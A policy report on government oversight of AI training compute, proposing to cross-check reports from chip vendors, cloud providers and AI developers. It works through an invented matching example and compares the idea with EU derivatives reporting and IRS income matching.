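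When developers do report, independent assessors can help check what they say. In the autumn of 2026 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic's internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research. But Anthropic could redact non-public information from the published results. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material.

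Anthropic said its aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is legitimate for training compute too, because a competitor that knows how much compute was used to train a model can judge how efficient its developer's methods are. That is a good reason to leave the figures out of public reports, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator. The 2024 proposal would have treated every answer as confidential. The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact what they publish, as long as they send the government an unredacted copy.

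### Disputes over legal authority

The 2024 proposal was open to challenge because it relied on the Defense Production Act to monitor mostly commercial models. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know which companies could supply advanced models and how reliable those models were. The Act also gives the president broad power to require reports, including for studies of the country's industrial base.

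The objection is that a permanent duty to report quarterly on training and safety tests looks more like regulation than a study. The January 2024 survey was easier to defend, because BIS has long surveyed industries that matter to defence. No court decided whether BIS could require the quarterly reports, since the rule never took effect.

A new statute would be legally safer. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a definition in a statute is harder to challenge in court than one in a regulation, but much harder to pass. Congress can combine statute and regulation by setting a threshold and letting an agency refine it. For compute reports, that would mean letting the agency lower the threshold as well as raise it, and add questions about suppliers.

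## Matching the three sets of records

Vendors, cloud providers and developers each have a different part of the information about who uses AI chips. A public body that received reports from all three could compare them, much as a tax office compares the wages that employers report with the income that employees declare. No government does this for AI compute yet.

### The procedure

Matching works best for capacity, because the provider and the developer can both count the same chips on the same day. The steps could be as follows:

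1. At the end of each quarter, every provider lists its tenants and the running capacity it supplies to each, along with its own use and any chips it has not yet switched on. Every developer lists its suppliers and the capacity it gets from each. Vendors list their deliveries by buyer.
2. All of them give the number and model of the chips, and the public body converts these to H100e itself.
3. The body links the reports using a code for each corporate group and a contract number that both parties quote. Finance already has a code for companies, the Legal Entity Identifier.
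4. It removes capacity that one provider has rented from another and rented out again.
5. It compares each provider's figure for a developer with the developer's figure for that provider.
6. It checks each owner's chips against the vendors' deliveries.
7. It investigates the differences that remain, starting with the largest.

For the sixth step, each provider's figures should satisfy

chips owned + chips rented in = chips rented out + own use + chips not yet running.

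The chips a company owns are all those that vendors have delivered to it, minus any it has resold or scrapped.

### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, Cloud A owns 300,000 H100e and Cloud B owns 150,000. Reseller R owns no chips, but rents 80,000 H100e from Cloud A and rents them to others. Developers X and Y each use more than one supplier.

| Supplier | Customer | Supplier's figure (H100e) | Customer's figure (H100e) |
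|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | Developer X | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Cloud A | Reseller R | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Cloud B | Developer X | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Cloud B | Developer Y | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Reseller R | Developer Y | 60,000 | 70,000 |
| Reseller R | Small customers | 20,000 | No report |

The suppliers' figures add up to 460,000 H100e, which is more than the two clouds own. The sublease causes the error. Cloud A reports 80,000 H100e as rented to R, and R reports the same chips as rented to Y and some small customers. The correction is

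capacity in the hands of final users = all capacity rented out − capacity rented in for resale

460,000 − 80,000 = 380,000 H100e.

The public body should delete Cloud A's entry for R and keep R's own entries. Deleting R's entries instead would give the same total but leave Y's share 60,000 H100e too low. After the correction, X has 200,000 H100e, Y has 160,000 and the small customers have 20,000.

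R and Y still disagree by 10,000 H100e, and the reports alone are not enough to tell which of them is wrong. Suppose Y had counted everything in its contract, but R's logs show that R had not yet switched on the last 10,000. The body would then keep R's figure.

Vendors report deliveries of 300,000 H100e to Cloud A, 150,000 to Cloud B and 26,000 to a Company Z. Cloud A has rented out 240,000, uses 20,000 itself and has not yet switched on 40,000, so its figures balance. Cloud B's figures also balance, with 140,000 rented out and 10,000 not yet switched on. Company Z has enough chips for a large training run but does not appear in any other report. It might be a bank, a research institute or a new AI developer, so the body would have to ask.

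Training compute is much harder to match. Suppose X reports that it used its chips at Cloud A for 90 days to train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At a quarter of peak speed, those chips could have performed about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. The report is plausible, but so is a figure 30 times as large. Matching would expose a developer that claimed more training than its chips could do, but it would miss one that underreported to stay under a threshold. To catch underreporting, the body would need to inspect the developer's job logs or the provider's measurements of use.

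### Which records cover which developers

The table compares the records in five cases, from the point of view of the US government. It assumes that American companies must report their internal use as well as their rentals, and that foreign resellers and developers do not report. The grades mean:

- **None:** the government learns nothing useful about the developer.
- **Partial:** it gets a lead, such as the name of the owner or reseller, or finds the developer only in some circumstances.
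- **Reported:** it learns the developer's name and capacity, but at least part of the figure has no independent confirmation.
- **Checked:** other companies' records confirm the whole figure.

| Records | Rents from several clouds | In-house lab | Developer and landlord | Foreign, behind a reseller | New and unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | None | Partial | Partial | None | Partial |
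| Providers | Reported | Reported | Reported | Partial | Partial |
| Developers | Reported | Reported | Reported | None | None |
| Vendors and providers | Reported | Reported | Reported | Partial | Reported |
| Vendors and developers | Reported | Reported | Reported | None | Partial |
| Providers and developers | Checked | Reported | Reported | Partial | Partial |
| All three | Checked | Reported | Checked | Partial | Reported |

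Anthropic, for example, rents compute from several clouds. Vendors' records could confirm how many chips each cloud owned, but they would not list Anthropic or show how the cloud divided its chips among tenants. The government could get Anthropic's total by adding up the clouds' reports or from Anthropic's own report. The only real check is to compare reports from both sides of each contract, and that check is weaker when the cloud is also a major investor in the developer.

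Matching adds least when the developer belongs to the cloud provider, as Google DeepMind does. Vendors' delivery records would limit the total compute Google could report, but Google would write both the provider's report and the developer's report, so agreement between the two would prove little about DeepMind's share. An auditor would have to examine Google's internal allocation records.

SpaceX is both a developer and a landlord. The capacity left for its own lab is

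chips owned − chips not yet running − chips rented out + chips rented in.

Vendors can confirm the chips SpaceX owns, its tenants can confirm what it rents out, and outside clouds can confirm what it rents from them. Any two of these sets of records would leave one of those amounts unconfirmed, so this is the only case in which a full check requires all three. Even then, finding out how many chips are waiting to be installed would require an inspection or relying on SpaceX's word.

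Suppose a foreign developer rents chips in Virginia through a reseller in Singapore. The American cloud would report the reseller's name and the amount it rented, which is a useful lead. Vendors would name only the cloud, and the developer would report nothing. The government could get closer to identifying the developer by requiring American clouds to collect customer lists from their resellers, as the 2024 customer-identification proposal would have done in part, though a dishonest reseller could still give a false name.

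A new developer that doesn't register will be missing from the developers' reports. Its provider will name it if it rents a large cluster, and the vendor will name it if it buys chips, so the government needs the providers' and the vendors' records to cover both cases. The developers' reports make the search easier, because the government can rule out developers it already knows about, but they can't replace either of the other two sets of records.

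### Two-sided reporting in finance

The European Union has tried a similar approach with derivatives, financial contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Both parties generally have to report each contract to a trade repository, a company that collects the reports for regulators. The repository pairs the two reports and compares their details.

Reporting began in 2014, and the first official figure showed that only 40% of swaps reports matched properly, according to Risk.net's *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*. The share of reports without a partner fell from about 30% in mid-2024 to 10–12% at the end of 2025, according to the *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. These shares are not directly comparable with the 40% figure, because two reports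 can pair up and still disagree on the details.

ESMA gives much of the credit to a common reporting format. Regulators also raised 228 problems with 86 individual companies, and a year later the number of misreported derivatives had at least halved in 149 of those cases. But when two parties report different numbers of trades, ESMA cannot tell in advance which one made the mistake. If the parties are in different countries, two regulators may have to investigate.

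Compute reports would be far easier to handle because there would be far fewer of them. ESMA reported at a webinar on its findings that it had 184,000 reporting parties and 13.8 billion events in 2025. If 50 AI developers had five suppliers each, each side would file 250 entries a quarter. If 12% failed to match, the public body would have 30 entries to sort out. Even if 60% failed, as with the early swaps reports, it would have only 150.

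ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) lists two-sided reporting among the three largest sources of cost for companies in transaction reporting, mainly because they must trace and correct mismatches. Extrapolating from a small survey, ESMA estimates that the EU's three main reporting regimes cost companies €1.0–4.2 billion a year to run. It recommends that when a financial company, such as a bank, trades with a non-financial one, the financial company report for both. Non-financial companies make up about 55% of reporting parties but account for less than 10% of trades.

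ESMA rejected fully one-sided reporting because regulators would lose an independent source of data. Its own proposal has some of the same weakness, since a bank that reports for both sides cannot independently check its own reports. ESMA acknowledges that companies would need strong internal controls to compensate. For AI compute, a sensible version would let cloud providers report for their smaller customers and require separate reports only from the largest developers.

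### What tax matching catches and misses

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) compares tax returns with reports of income from employers, banks and others, and can use those reports to find people who have not filed anything. According to the IRS's *Compliance presence*, it closed 987,460 cases of mismatched returns in the 2025 fiscal year and assessed $5.9 billion in additional tax. In a separate program, it used the same outside reports to find people who had filed no return, closing 592,773 cases and assessing nearly $2.9 billion. A cloud provider's report could reveal an unregistered developer in the same way.

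Third-party reports probably also make people more honest. In the IRS's *Tax Gap Estimates for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022), the misreporting rate is 1% for wages and 55% for the income of sole proprietors, which third parties rarely report to the IRS. Matching does not explain the whole difference, because employers also withhold tax from wages, and the IRS finds that withholding raises compliance further. Compute reporting would have no equivalent of withholding.

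The IRS has often found more mismatches than it could investigate. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reported in *Automated Underreporter Program Tax Assessments Have Increased Significantly* (2015) that the IRS received about 2.1 billion outside reports for 2013 and routinely found more than 20 million mismatched returns a year, but selected only about 5 million for review. TIGTA (2017) found that the IRS worked on an even smaller share of the mismatches in employers' own tax returns, 17% of 137,272 cases for 2013.

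The IRS also could not match about 3.8 million income statements for 2004, worth some $150 billion, because their identification numbers were missing or wrong. It said that fixing the problem would cost more than it was worth, according to Accounting Today's *IRS mismatches contribute to tax gap*. With a few hundred compute contracts to match, a small staff could check every company code before the first reports arrived and follow up every mismatch afterwards.

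### Who could hold the records

In the United States, the Commerce Department is the most obvious choice, since its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already surveys companies. But BIS also enforces export controls, so a provider might worry that reporting a foreign tenant would start an investigation. The new Commerce office that the FRONTIER Act would create could keep the reporting separate from enforcement. A private repository makes sense for billions of derivatives reports, but for a few hundred entries it would mainly add another company that could leak them.

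Moving the records to a separate office would not be enough, because agencies can share data. In 2025 the IRS agreed to check names and addresses for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE asked about more than 1.2 million people and received last-known addresses for about 47,000, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal* (2026). The tax inspector general found that inconsistent formats in ICE's data had led to questionable matches, some involving incomplete or inaccurate addresses. A law on compute reporting should therefore specify which agencies may use the data and for what purposes.

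Providers already guard this kind of information closely. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts, including three from the largest cloud companies. None would or could say how many GPUs were in each cloud region.

Replacing company names with codes would offer little protection, because there are so few large developers that people could identify them by size. Published totals could also reveal too much. If the government announced that X and Y had 360,000 H100e between them, X could subtract its own 200,000 and learn Y's exact capacity. Collecting less information would protect companies better. The public body needs the two parties, the contract number, the chips and the date, but not prices, code or details of individual jobs. Detailed logs could stay with the providers unless the figures didn't match. The body could also tell R and Y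 about their mismatch without revealing anything about X.

### Which government can demand which record

A government may have authority over a record because the chips are on its territory, the company is based there, or the company wants to sell there. For example, an American cloud company might own Nvidia chips in Malaysia and rent them to a French developer that sells its models across the EU.

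| Record | Who can most easily demand it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's deliveries | United States | Nvidia may not know about later resales |
| The cloud's list of tenants | United States or Malaysia | One country's law may restrict disclosure to the other |
| The developer's report | France or the EU | The United States and Malaysia would need their cooperation |

If a Malaysian company owned the chips instead, the United States would lose its direct authority over the list of tenants. It could still make future chip supplies conditional on receiving the list, which is roughly how the November 2026 export rule works, but it would have less influence over an operator that has all the chips it needs or can buy from Huawei. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that laws about computers in other countries are hard to enforce and that other governments may contest them.

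Most governments cannot rely on territory at all. The same researchers surveyed the sites of six large cloud companies in October 2023 and found GPUs in only 30 countries. China and the United States had 49 of the 101 cloud regions with GPUs. The survey is old, left out TPUs and private clusters, and counted regions instead of chips. Still, this concentration means an agreement among a few governments could cover much of the world's compute.

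Those governments could check individual entries without exchanging their whole registers. The United States could send France only the entry for the French developer, and France could reply that it matched or give the difference. This would work only if both countries used the same company codes, reporting dates and definition of running capacity. China would be much less likely to confirm entries for its developers, so the chips they rent abroad would remain the hardest to match.

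### A voluntary scheme

Eight companies could start without a new law: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX. They include four of the five developers that probably used the most compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that those four used about 84% of the five developers' total. Adding Meta would cover all five.

The developers could permit their suppliers to disclose the contracts. If each company sent its figures to a neutral body, competitors would not have to see one another's data. A year of this would probably be enough to find out whether the companies counted chips the same way and how many entries failed to match.

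A voluntary scheme would not find Company Z, because a developer that wants to stay hidden would not join. It would also reveal little about foreign developers that rent compute through resellers. A member could also leave just when its figures became important, for example before a large training run. The scheme would be a good pilot, but a government could not rely on it to enforce a law.

### Whether the gain is worth the burden

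Sceptics can argue that governments already know who the leading developers are. Outside estimates of their capacity are also fairly good. For both OpenAI and Anthropic, the upper end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the end of 2025 is only about twice the lower end. Few decisions would change if a regulator learned that Anthropic had 1.4 million H100e instead of 1.2 million. The register would also be a target for spies.

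The direct cost is a weaker objection. BIS expected its 2024 proposal to take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, which would cost about $1 million at $200 an hour. Matching would cost more, because companies would have to resolve discrepancies between their records and vendors would have to report too. But even $10 million would be about 0.1% of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. ESMA's experience with non-financial companies suggests that costs would rise quickly if the rules covered thousands of small customers.

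How much matching the records helps depends on what the government wants to do with the figures. Press reports and company filings are nearly enough to list today's frontier developers, so matching would add little. It would help more with enforcing a legal threshold, because the companies nearest the threshold have the most reason to report a low figure. It would help even more with an international agreement to limit AI compute, because other countries would have little reason to accept a developer's unconfirmed total.
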